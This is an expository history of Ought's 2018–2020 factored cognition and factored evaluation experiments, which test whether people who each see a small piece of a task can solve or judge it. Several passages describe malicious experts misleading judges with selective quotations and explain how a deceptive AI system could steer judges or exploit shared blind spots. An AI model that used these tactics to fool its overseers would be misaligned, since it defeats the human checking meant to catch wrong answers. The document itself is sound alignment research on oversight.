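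His example was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes, counting itself. He didn't know how to solve it. He was 75 percent confident he could do it in five hours, but doubted he would get far in ten minutes. He imagined the first player thinking of three approaches and listing jobs for later players, who would investigate each approach, summarize how promising it looked, then read the summaries and choose one. A player who found the choice was a mistake would record why and go back to the summaries.

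Shlegeris expected the slowdown to depend on the task. He guessed that building the visible part of a web application in ten-minute pieces would take him less than twice the usual time, because the steps follow an obvious order. He thought that translating a complicated English sentence into natural French, without translation software, might be impossible no matter how many copies of him took part. He admitted that this example was rather unfair, since the translation would also take him a long time without the ten-minute limit.

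Ben Goldhaber built the Relay app for Ought and ran the game from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes, and the players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. They worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One Project Euler puzzle asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are about 190 million ways, so a player needs a mathematical idea as well as a working program.

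Unlike Mosaic, Relay has no tree. Each player can see the original puzzle and everything earlier players left, and only the time limit keeps them from understanding all of it. Ought wanted to see what strategies people would come up with if nobody told them how to divide the work.

Participants solved 4 of 40 puzzles. In late 2018, Ought counted 98 sign-ups, 281 turns and about 47 hours of work. A longer account from 2020 gives 103 players and 48 hours, a difference too small to matter.

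The alignment researcher John Wentworth later cited Relay as evidence against splitting problems up in this way, but its low success rate, four out of 40, may partly reflect how little time each puzzle received. Players spent 47 hours on the 40 puzzles, or about 70 minutes each, and Ought thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Fifteen of the puzzles got fewer than five turns, which is less than 50 minutes. Many puzzles therefore received no more work than one person might have needed, even before accounting for the time each new player took to catch up.

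The estimate from Mosaic, though based on a very different task, gives a rough idea of how many players a fair test might need. At twelve times the solo time, a puzzle that takes one person 20 minutes would need 24 players, and a 90-minute puzzle would need 108. The longest chain in Relay had 41. The four successes suggest that some puzzles need far fewer players than the estimate implies, but the 36 failures provide little evidence of how many the others need.

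### Notes for the next player

Players solved a puzzle called Prize Strings in three turns, building quickly on each other's work. The task is to count the different 30-day attendance records a pupil can have without being absent three days in a row or late more than once. The puzzle seems well suited to a relay because, to extend a record by one day, a program needs to know only how many absences the record ends with (none, one or two) and whether the pupil has already been late. That makes six categories, which a player can explain to the next in a few lines.

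Other chains came close to a solution. After thirteen turns on a puzzle called A Scoop of Blancmange, one chain gave an answer that was off by one hundred-millionth, which Project Euler counts as wrong. Seven people made significant progress on Empty Chairs but did not finish it.

The chain of 41 players worked on Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, each digit differs from the next by one, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program tracked which digits had appeared so far, but one line marked the first digit of each number as missing. A program with this mistake rejects 9876543210, which meets both conditions, because the only 9 is at the front. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, after almost seven hours of work, and it probably contributed to the failure.

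A programmer who had written the whole program might have found the mistake quickly by trying it on small cases. In the relay, each player had to learn what the puzzle required, what the program did and what the row of marks was for before they could see that the line was wrong, and ten minutes was barely enough time for that. The players could have written tests for each part, a strategy Ought found helpful, but each new player still had to decide whether to trust the existing work.

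This has some bearing on the trust claim, though nobody designed Relay to test it. As far as anyone knows, all 41 players wanted the right answer. If an honest mistake can survive that many readers with ten minutes each, someone planting one might not have to hide it very well.

One participant later said that for some puzzles, ten minutes was enough to understand the problem and follow the solution so far. Other turns began with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and a few times the participant spent the full ten minutes reading. Turns went best when there was a well-defined task to do. One puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which the participant could write without understanding the rest. Finding a bug was often harder to separate from the rest of the work because it required understanding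 both the puzzle and the program.

Players gradually got better at leaving such jobs for each other. They labelled their notes so that later players could skip parts, crossed out what was no longer useful, and spent some turns just tidying up. Ought also recommended restating the problem in simpler terms and keeping a list that separates tasks that are ready to do from those that still need to be made more concrete. Goldhaber later added that it helps to decide first what each piece of work must return to whoever requested it. These are good habits for any team, and Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which kinds of decomposition are most promising.

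### Why Relay settled so little

Ought acknowledged several weaknesses in the experiment. The players varied greatly in skill, and some could not have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time, so a chain could fail for reasons unrelated to splitting up the work. Most players were also new to the game. Playing well requires leaving things in better order for the next person instead of making as much progress as possible, and people usually needed several attempts to get used to this. Because the players were mostly strangers, they could not be sure that earlier work was free of bugs, and sometimes it wasn't.

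Ought also never had comparable people solve the same puzzles alone under controlled conditions. It recorded how long the groups spent on each puzzle, but for an unsolved puzzle this is only the time until people stopped trying. It concluded that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. Goldhaber said he could not tell whether the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software was to blame, and that there was not much to conclude about factored cognition.

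The four solved puzzles support a weak form of the capability claim. If a puzzle takes a person at least 20 minutes, nobody could finish it in a single ten-minute turn, but a few chains did. Christiano would have expected this result, but it is also compatible with Yudkowsky's view. He doubted that groups could handle ideas that take longer to learn than the time any member has, and the Relay volunteers were programmers who brought years of mathematics and programming to each ten-minute turn.

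### Any computation from two examples

Derek Elkins, a programmer who joined Ought in November 2018, studied what question trees can do in principle. His program Affable, which replaced Patchwork, lets a person answer a question by asking sub-questions, records the person's steps, and repeats them automatically whenever the same situation comes up.

This can save a lot of work. Suppose someone has to carry out an instruction on every item of a list. If the list is empty, there is nothing to do. Otherwise, the person asks one worker to apply the instruction to the first item and another to deal with the rest of the list. Because the person doesn't need to look at the instruction or the items, the software can split up any list for any instruction without help once it has recorded both cases.

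Elkins used the lambda calculus, a notation from the 1930s in which everything is a function and which can express anything that a computer can compute. He asked Affable what two expressions evaluate to:

(λx.x)(λy.y)

(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)

The function λx.x returns its input. In the first expression that input is λy.y, so the answer is λy.y. The function λx.λy.x takes two inputs and returns the first, so the answer to the second expression is λw.w. Elkins worked these out in small steps by following the CEK machine, an established procedure that tracks the current expression, the values of the variables and the remaining work.

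After these two examples, Affable could evaluate every other expression in the lambda calculus without more help, including ones that raise a number to a power and ones that run forever. Ought reported that Elkins confirmed this by reading the recorded steps as a program. Two examples are enough because the language has only three kinds of expression: variables, functions, and functions applied to an input. The first example contains all three. The second adds a variable that is not the most recent one, so the person has to look further back to find its value.

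Since the lambda calculus can express any computation, a tree of small questions can carry out any computation. Stuhlmüller had pointed out earlier that year that if a tree of people fails to solve a problem, it is because the people could not find the right program by combining short pieces of work, not because the tree could not run it.

Affable's success is not evidence that people can do this. Computer scientists had worked out the CEK machine decades before, so Elkins did not have to discover how to evaluate an expression, and he already understood the whole procedure when he broke it into steps. The clerks who play chess by Shannon's method likewise follow a procedure that had already been worked out.

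Affable is also a small instance of Yudkowsky's "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The recorded steps are the same whether an expression adds two numbers or works out how to deceive someone, and after the second example no person is involved who could notice the difference.

Stuhlmüller proposed making the search for a decomposition part of the tree itself. The first sub-question would be "What approach should we take to this problem?", and the next would be what result that approach gives. If the problem was hard, a group could spend more time on the first question, or even ask how best to search for an approach. Ought thought this kind of reasoning would be critical to both the promise and the challenge of factored cognition, but did not seriously test it in its 2018 experiments.

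Stuhlmüller was less sure about problems that people normally solve only after long learning, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. By then, a student has solved many easier exercises and built up an intuition for the subject. A tree of people with 15 minutes each would have to put all of that in writing, and he said it wasn't entirely clear to him how. He suggested starting with a detailed written analysis of what each relevant sentence in the textbook means, so that workers could later check whether one statement follows from another. The difficulty is similar to the one in Yudkowsky's example of Hessian-free optimization.

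### Ought's verdict

Ought was reluctant to draw conclusions from the Mosaic sessions, but if pressed would call factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with some more practice and more time per question. It also thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

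The verdict seems fair, though it's unclear what result would have been surprising, since Ought had not published a forecast of how many questions the groups would solve or how much slower they would be than one reader. The prediction about future SAT questions is more useful because somebody could check it, but even a perfect score would come from educated adults using reading skills they already had. If an amplified system is to go far beyond its workers, it can't rely on what they already know. Ought therefore planned to move towards much finer steps, closer to explicit algorithms for representing concepts and reasoning with them, which would test the idea better but be harder for the participants.

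The experiments soon changed direction. Stuhlmüller described the biggest change as a switch from splitting up the work of answering a question to splitting up the work of evaluating answers. In the experiments that followed, experts wrote the answers, and people who could see only small parts of the evidence had to choose between them.

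## Judges who could read only 650 characters, 2019

In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting up the work of producing answers, which it called factored generation, to splitting up the work of judging them, which it called factored evaluation. In Ought's example, a participant in factored generation lists the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in factored evaluation says whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

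### Why Ought switched

Ought saw no point in rebuilding experts' ability out of small pieces if they could already answer a question well. It wanted to use machine learning systems in the same way, with developers free to train them by whatever method worked best, as long as somebody could judge the results.

The size of the trees was another reason. After a few experiments, Ought had found that answering any interesting question took an extremely large tree. Oracles could replace the easy branches, but someone still had to choose which branches to explore. Ought considered giving that choice to an adversary who wins by finding a place where the decomposition fails, which is already close to factored evaluation.

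Ought was also thinking about how to train a model. A tree that produces answers gives the model examples to copy, but if the model can't copy them exactly, the examples don't show its trainers whether a difference is a harmless rewording or a serious error. A tree that compares answers helps them tell, because the judge's choice can serve as a reward. This changes the distillation step in Christiano's loop from imitation to reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. Ought described factored evaluation as effectively the same as amplification with that kind of distillation.

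The change partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that exact imitation of a person is too hard, since an exact copy is no longer needed. But it makes his warning about searching for whatever people approve of more pressing, because a model trained on judges' choices does that search. If judges reliably accept some kind of wrong answer, training will tend to produce it, so judges have to choose correctly even when somebody is trying hard to fool them.

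### Is checking easier than producing?

Ought's remaining reason was that evaluating a solution is often easier than finding one. It gave the example of a Sudoku, which may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. Sudoku is a favourable example because it belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and many problems are not in that class.

Producing an answer is sometimes easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a question with many correct answers is easier to answer, because any one will do, while a checker may have to decide whether a borderline answer counts. Similarly, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but someone who sees only the product can't easily confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if the checker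 can ask for the two primes. Judges in factored evaluation do something similar when they ask questions.

This works less well for claims that something is absent. A critic can point to the line of a program that contains a security hole, but no line proves that the program has none. Missing evidence is also hard to point to. In its next experiment, which scored judges on the steps of short arguments, Ought (2020) found that they often failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

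Later work on language models gives Ought's claim some support. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems step by step. On all but a few problems, they judged a larger share of the steps accurately than they had solved correctly. Some of this advantage may be luck, because a checker choosing at random between two verdicts would be right half the time.

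Mathematics also has an exact standard of correctness, but most of the questions amplification is meant for do not. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that in fields without such a standard, a checker gives only an approximate judgement, so using it to select answers raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any of them is correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026) treats aesthetic judgement as a separate case, because people can recognize great prose without being able to explain why it is great. This is a problem for factored evaluation, because a judgement nobody can explain is hard to divide among several people.

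Ought's judges only had to pick the better of two answers, which is easier than deciding whether a single answer is right. But they could read only 650 characters, whereas someone checking a Sudoku can see the whole grid.

### The rules

A typical game began with a review from the music site Pitchfork and a question about what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or roughly 110 words, so could never read the whole review. Two experts who could read all of it each proposed an answer.

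Ought asked one expert to be as accurate and honest as possible. The other had to trick the judge with an answer that seemed plausible but would be clearly wrong to anyone who read the full text. According to Stuhlmüller, the malicious expert's reward depended on fooling the judge, while Ought relied on the honest expert to do the right thing.

The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Both experts answered each one, and the malicious expert could lie again. A new judge, who saw only that question and the two replies, then chose between them under the same rules. This judge could also ask questions, which went to further judges. A branch ended when a judge chose an answer without asking anything.

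The rules prohibited both experts from misquoting the review or misstating where a quotation came from, so the judges at the bottom could rely on the quotations being accurate. An accurate quotation can still mislead, though. If a reviewer praised a song in one sentence and took it back in the next, a malicious expert could quote only the praise.

### One question, two levels down

In a talk in June 2019, Stuhlmüller used a Wikipedia article to show how a game could go. The article describes Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The top judge has to decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert answers that the approach had fundamental problems, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Someone who hasn't read the article has little reason to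 prefer either answer.

The top judge asks for the best argument for one answer over the other. The reply is that the television programme *MythBusters* proved people can build a boat out of pykrete, which suggests the project could have worked. The judge then asks how strong this argument is.

One level down, a second judge sees this question with two replies, one calling the argument strong and the other saying that some claims refute it. The second judge asks whether one of those claims would refute the argument if it were true. The answer is yes, so the judge asks whether the claim is true.

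Two levels down, a third judge has to decide whether the *MythBusters* team doubted that pykrete would work at scale. One expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof. The other quotes a passage saying the team built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. The third judge can easily pick the second passage without knowing anything about the war or the commanders. The second judge then has reason to call the argument weak, and the top judge has less reason to think the project could have worked.

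The top judge still knows only that one argument for the wrong answer has failed, which is enough if that argument was the best one available. The example also suits the method because a single passage settles the question at the lowest level. A music review may convey an opinion through its tone without stating it, and then no short quotation would settle the question.

### What 150 hours a week produced

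Ought reported that by October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a combined 150-plus hours a week. All the Mosaic sessions and Relay games of 2018 had taken about 100 hours in total. Ought had advertised for contractors at $25 an hour, who could take their turns at any time of day.

Even so, Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on reading questions. It did not report how often judges picked the honest answer, so outsiders could not tell how close it was to showing this.

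One problem was that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, so the malicious expert could win because of a mistake unrelated to the strategy. Ought therefore began looking into ensembling, in which several people do the same work and then vote.

If a result depends on ten judgements all being right, and each judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, all ten will be right only about 60 percent of the time. Having three people make each judgement and taking the majority answer raises this to about 93 percent, but takes three times as many judgements. The 93 percent figure holds only if the three judges make their mistakes independently. Voting helps when one judge is careless, but much less when the malicious expert has written something that would fool almost anyone.

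The trees also grew too large, although Ought had switched to factored evaluation partly to avoid this. In an extreme case, a game ran for more than two months without anybody choosing an answer to the original question. By then it had 42 sub-questions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments, about four and a half per question. If every judge had used all six questions the rules allowed, the tree would have had 42 sub-questions after two levels (6 + 36) and 258 after three.

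Ought could not tell from an unfinished game whether the judges would have chosen correctly, so participants could work for weeks without producing a result to score.

### Following one branch

Ought responded with a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore just one path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. A path through three levels includes three sub-questions instead of as many as 258. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, a regular summary of research in the field, Rohin Shah compared the shortcut to debate, which also follows a single branch, and listed such shortcuts among the reasons for Ought's switch to evaluation.

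The shortcut makes most sense if the wrong answer depends on a lie in one particular place. Both experts have read the text, so both should know where the lie is. If the judges reject the lie, the wrong answer fails, and nobody needs to check the other branches. This is an improvement on using oracles because the experimenter no longer chooses the branch alone, and someone who wants the method to fail also has a say.

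But a malicious expert could support a wrong answer with a dozen slight exaggerations instead of one lie. Each reply would seem acceptable even though the overall picture was false, and no single path would expose this. The rule also requires the experts to agree on a path, even though one of them is trying to deceive the judge. Participants in an experiment may cooperate so that the game can finish, but a deceptive AI system would have a strong incentive to steer the judges away from its weakest claim.

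### Strategies that did not emerge

Ought had hoped that people would discover good ways to ask questions if it gave them rules, feedback and a reason to win. Some useful habits did appear, but many of the strategies depended on the details of the game or on the fact that the texts were Pitchfork reviews. Ought wanted strategies that would also work on open-ended questions. Ought described four of the attempts:

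| Strategy | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Claim Validation | Splits each answer into separate claims, then asks the experts for evidence and for arguments about whose evidence is better |
| Malicious Credences | Asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, which parts may mislead, and what evidence would help most |
| What procedure should I use? | Asks the experts how to decide between the answers, then follows that procedure |
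| Factored Justification, or Factored Explanation | Asks for a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, then checks the two arguments |

Claim Validation gives the judge something definite to check, but an answer can be misleading even if every claim in it is true. Malicious Credences gives the judge the honest expert's warnings about where to look, and false warnings from the other expert. Asking for a procedure, an idea from Christiano and Ought's William Saunders, is ambitious because it leaves the choice of decomposition to the experts. The malicious expert can then propose a procedure that favours the wrong answer, so someone must judge the procedures too. Factored Justification shows the whole argument at the start, which makes it harder for an expert to change the argument later. Ought's next experiment used a similar format.

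Ought thought that none of the four was sufficient, though each had something worth developing. It concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies full-time, and that a background in probability and logic helped. Its staff would now design the strategies themselves and test whether participants could carry them out, starting with single-layer trees.

### Better craft or a theory?

The need for probability and logic doesn't by itself mean that amplification needs a formal theory. Logic helps a judge notice that several supporting claims can all be true while the conclusion is false. Probability helps a judge weigh a quotation that a reviewer might well have written whether or not they liked the album. A good analyst uses both without a theory of reasoning. Ought also set up a board of ten academics to review its experiments, which suggests that it still saw much of the problem as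 one of experimental method.

However, a good strategy has to meet a fairly exact condition. A judge who follows it must always pick the honest answer after receiving correct answers to the sub-questions, and judges who ask no sub-questions must also choose correctly. The judges just above them then receive correct answers, so they choose correctly too, and the same holds all the way to the top. The method works if somebody can find such a strategy.

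Single-layer trees are a sensible way to look for a strategy that works. An experimenter can give a judge correct answers to the sub-questions and see whether the judge picks the honest expert. If not, the experimenter can change the strategy and try again. Experiments can improve this craft without a formal theory.

The condition has to hold against every possible malicious expert, not only those Ought could hire. Ought tried to compensate by giving malicious experts advantages that honest experts lacked. In Shah's view, if honest experts won reliably however powerful the malicious expert was, that would be strong evidence that the setup rewards honest answers, but the experiments so far were too exploratory for any big conclusions. An expert with extra advantages is still a person, and other people have some chance of understanding that person's tricks. Extending the results beyond human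 experts requires an argument as well as data. Existing theory offered limited help, because economists who study how to pay experts usually assume that the employer eventually sees at least part of the outcome.

Designing strategies in advance also gives up some of amplification's original appeal. Dewey had favoured approaches like amplification partly because researchers wouldn't have to foresee and solve every important problem beforehand. If participants mostly follow a strategy written by Ought's staff, its safety depends heavily on what the staff foresaw. Participants who see only 650 characters can still notice a typing error or an absurd reply, but they won't notice much else.

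### What Christiano wanted to learn

In July 2019 Christiano, a donor to Ought and a member of its board, explained publicly why he considered it one of the most promising projects in AI alignment. The experiments were meant to test whether dividing the judging among several people makes it possible to get good work from experts when that work is too complex for one person to judge. He called the reading limit a warm-up for cases where experts know things they could not explain to one judge in any reasonable time.

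Factored evaluation was a major part of his best guess about how to align AI, and he thought developers might train AI systems to take over the participants' roles. He wanted the experiments to be working well at scale before any AI system was powerful enough to take part. He expected to learn enough along the way to revise the scheme substantially or reject it, while mistakes would still do little harm.

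This was a stronger commitment to experiments than his 2018 reply to Yudkowsky, because he now accepted that they might lead him to give up the scheme. But he did not say what result would make him give it up, and Ought's first months of play could not distinguish a flawed scheme from badly chosen questions.

In June 2019, Stuhlmüller hoped to have "relatively conclusive evidence" within about a year on whether the scheme could work for limited sets of questions. Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019.

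## Arguments checked one step at a time, January 2020

In the games of 2019, a judge could question two experts for weeks without reaching a verdict. Ought's next experiment replaced the conversation with complete arguments that experts wrote in advance, much as in the Factored Justification strategy. Each judge read one step of an argument and estimated whether it was sound. William Saunders and four colleagues at Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Every argument now ended in a verdict, so Ought could report how often people who each see only a small part of an argument get the right answer. Rohin Shah, reviewing Ought's October update in the Alignment Newsletter, had been looking forward to experiments powerful enough to support more solid conclusions.

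### Building a claim tree

Each trial began with a random film review from the critic Roger Ebert's website. An expert read the whole review and wrote one claim about it, called the root claim. The expert had to be at least 90 percent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. One root claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by writing subclaims to support it and finding quotations to support each subclaim. Another expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step with rebuttals, such as a quotation showing that a line meant something else in context. Rebutters could only quote the review, not explain what was wrong with the argument.

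Ought called the result a claim tree and made three versions of each one. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with supporting quotations and rebuttals. At depth 2, the tree also had subclaims between the root claim and the quotations and rebuttals. A depth-2 tree with three subclaims has four steps, because judges must decide whether the quotations support each subclaim and whether the subclaims together support the root claim.

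Each judge saw a single step and estimated, as a percentage, how likely a claim was to be true. A judge at the bottom of a depth-2 tree rated a subclaim given its quotations. A judge at the top rated the root claim, assuming all the subclaims were true. Neither saw the review or the rest of the tree, whereas the judge in a debate usually reads the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

The instruction to assume the subclaims makes this a more useful test than the games were. Ought could now measure how often judges at the bottom are right separately from how often judges higher up are right when they take the answers from below as correct, and nobody had to finish a tree first.

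### One bad step sinks the claim

At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their percentage estimates by taking a percentile. For example, if four judges give a step 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 percent. A step counted as valid if the combined figure was above a chosen threshold, and a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree was valid. Ought called this a "weakest-link" rule, since one invalid step was enough to reject the claim.

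The rule suits arguments in which every step is necessary. It can reject a claim that has enough support without the faulty step, and it can accept an argument whose small doubts add up to a large one. For example, if four independent steps each have an 80 percent chance of being sound, each passes a threshold of 50 percent, but the chance that all four are sound is only 41 percent.

Ought treated the expert's own view of the root claim as the ground truth. It scored the judges' verdicts by precision (the share of accepted claims that are true), recall (the share of true claims accepted) and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right). It cared most about precision because it most wanted to avoid accepting false claims.

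### Eleven accepted claims

Ought wrote 51 trees and analyzed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. The root claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. Participants made 2,722 judgments in total, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees, or about 7.5 per step.

The depth-0 trees showed that people couldn't guess the answers without an argument. The median estimate was 50 percent for true and false claims alike, and when participants had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right, slightly worse than chance. Any success at depth 1 or 2 therefore had to come from the arguments.

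For each depth, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80 percent:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
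| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The counts add up to 51 trees at depth 0 and at depth 1, but only 49 at depth 2. Ought apparently removed the two trees with too few judgments only from the last column, so the columns do not cover exactly the same claims.

At depth 2, judges accepted eleven claims, ten of them true. If the verdicts were unrelated to the truth, and Ought had fixed its settings beforehand, a result this good would happen about once in 560 tries. The judges also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

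Ought also looked for trees with a step that judges found very weak, meaning its 25th-percentile estimate was below 25 percent. It found nine among the 25 trees with false root claims and one among the 24 with true ones. This is the most direct evidence that people can catch a bad step without seeing the rest of the argument. In the other 16 trees with false root claims, judges found no step that weak.

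### Settings chosen after the fact

The depth-0 column gives some idea of how much Ought's choice of settings could inflate the results. These judges knew nothing about the reviews, but they accepted only two claims and both happened to be true, so their verdicts had perfect precision and slightly better accuracy than rejecting everything. Searching enough combinations of percentile and threshold will usually find one that looks good on the data used for the search.

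Other settings gave much worse results at depth 2:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought found that few combinations of settings gave high precision and accuracy. An experimenter choosing in advance might well have picked the median, which gave an accuracy of 0.55 with a threshold of 75 percent. Ought had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but decided the new experiment was too different for it to be useful. It could also have chosen the settings using some of the trees and tested them on the others, though with 49 trees neither group would have been large.

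The best settings for depth 2 are also rather strange. The 1st percentile of seven or eight estimates is almost the same as the lowest estimate. A tree had about 32 judgments on average and passed only if practically none of them was below 23 percent, so in effect any one judge could reject it.

A veto probably worked because the judges were too trusting. Their average estimate for most steps was above 50 percent, even when the expert had written the claim to be false, so the most sceptical judge helped correct this. But the test gets stricter with each added judge who can veto. If Ought had hired twice as many people and kept the same settings, it would probably have rejected more true claims. The number of judgments also varied from step to step, so the test was stricter for some trees than for others, for reasons unrelated to their arguments.

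### Meaning that does not fit in a quotation

To study individual mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent. At these settings, the judges rejected 12 true claims. Ought listed nine false claims that the judges accepted, although its precision and accuracy figures imply eight.

One of the false claims was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The film is about an anarchist group whose stunts embarrass companies. In the supporting quotations, the critic called its members "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", meaning that they were immature adults. A judge who sees only the words "kids" and "brats" can reasonably conclude that they are teenagers.

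In Ought's notation, S is the claim, q is the quotation and t is the full text:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The judges may have read the quotations correctly, since the claim is likely given only those words. The rebutter had only 200 characters to counter that impression. In some reviews, a 300-character passage would have been enough, but in others the necessary context was spread over about 5,000 characters. This critic mentions that one member of the group is a former aid worker who trained at Stanford, but the group could still be mostly teenagers. Someone reading the whole review picks up several such hints and doesn't have to choose which to quote.

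In another argument for a false claim, the error was at the top of the tree, in the step from the subclaims to the root claim. The root claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims connects the excitement with the politics, though together they seem to support the root claim. The rebutter couldn't point this out, because the review has no line stating what the argument left out.

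True claims were similarly hard to support when a critic conveyed an opinion indirectly. Ought's example is a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, endures a series of small cruelties. An old racist harasses her at the nursing home where she works, a driver ahead of her in traffic revs his engine and spews smoke, and a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of the book she is reading. The critic remarks that this scene will break the hearts of many people who read reviews. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence praises it, so an expert has nothing short to quote and the judges see a claim with little support.

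The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the critic later writes that the film is worth seeing. But critics often work this way. They may also spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word.

Ought expected larger trees to help with indirect evidence. An expert could write one subclaim that the critic describes Ruth with sympathy and another that the critic expects readers to recognize her annoyances. Judges could check each against a few lines. Somebody would still have to decide whether the subclaims amount to praise, since a dull film can have a sympathetic heroine. A reader of the full paragraph would decide partly from its tone, which the subclaims only describe. A larger tree seems more promising for the activists, because each hint about age is a fact that still holds outside its sentence.

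Not all the rejected claims had this problem. In 8 of the 12 cases, mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially, such as writing subclaims that were more specific than necessary. An argument can therefore fail under the weakest-link rule because of one careless line, even if every judge makes no mistakes.

### How errors add up

Ought hoped to move on to deeper trees and much longer texts. It thought a depth-5 tree should be able to reliably settle more kinds of claims than a depth-2 tree. If every claim has three subclaims, a depth-5 tree has 121 steps, with 1 at the top and 3, 9, 27 and 81 at the levels below.

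If a judge accepts each sound step 90 percent of the time, a sound tree with four steps passes with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and one with 121 steps passes with probability 0.9¹²¹, or about three in a million. False claims would also rarely pass with the deeper tree, but only because almost no claims would pass.

Ensembling can make up for this if the judges make their mistakes independently. The table shows what happens if a majority vote decides each step:

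| Judges per step | Sound step passes | Sound 4-step tree passes | Sound 121-step tree passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66% | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 89% | 3% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 97% | 35% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 90% |

With nine judges per step, a single claim would require 1,089 judgments, which would be expensive with people but not with software. The number of judges needed per step grows much more slowly than the tree, and researchers later used voting to help language models complete very long chains of steps.

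Ought's participants fell short of 90 percent. At the settings Ought used to study mistakes, half of the true claims failed in trees with about four steps. If every step was equally likely to pass, that implies a pass rate of about 85 percent per step, even after Ought combined several people's estimates. Some of the failures came from badly built trees, so better experts would raise the figure, but without a large improvement a depth-5 tree would be useless.

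### Mistakes that judges share

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict, with the probability approaching certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are independent just because the voters don't influence one another. Voters who see the same evidence tend to be right or wrong together. Ought's judges worked separately, but everyone who judged a step read the same quotations.

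Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, showed that adding jurors corrects for individual jurors who misread the evidence, but not for evidence that is itself misleading, such as a hair that the wind has carried from an innocent person to the scene of a crime. As the jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually below 100 percent. The quotation about rich kids is similarly misleading, so a hundred careful judges would probably make the same mistake as five.

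A few misleading steps can make a deep tree fail. Suppose 2 percent of sound steps come with quotations that make them look unsound to nearly every judge, and the judges make no other mistakes. The 121-step tree would then pass only about 9 percent of the time, no matter how many judges Ought hires.

Ought's participants made both individual and shared mistakes. They disagreed widely about the same steps, which suggests a lot of individual error that voting could reduce. But Ought found that judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence in eight of the nine false claims it listed as accepted. A step passed at these settings only if roughly three-quarters of its judges gave it more than 50 percent, so every step in these trees was accepted by a large majority of its judges.

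Voting can even make such mistakes more common. If each judge has only a 40 percent chance of noticing that something is missing, a majority of five independent judges will notice it only 32 percent of the time. Ought's best settings avoided this by letting the most sceptical judge decide, but they also rejected most of the true claims.

Replacing people with copies of a language model would not remove the problem of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Copies of the same model would presumably share even more mistakes.

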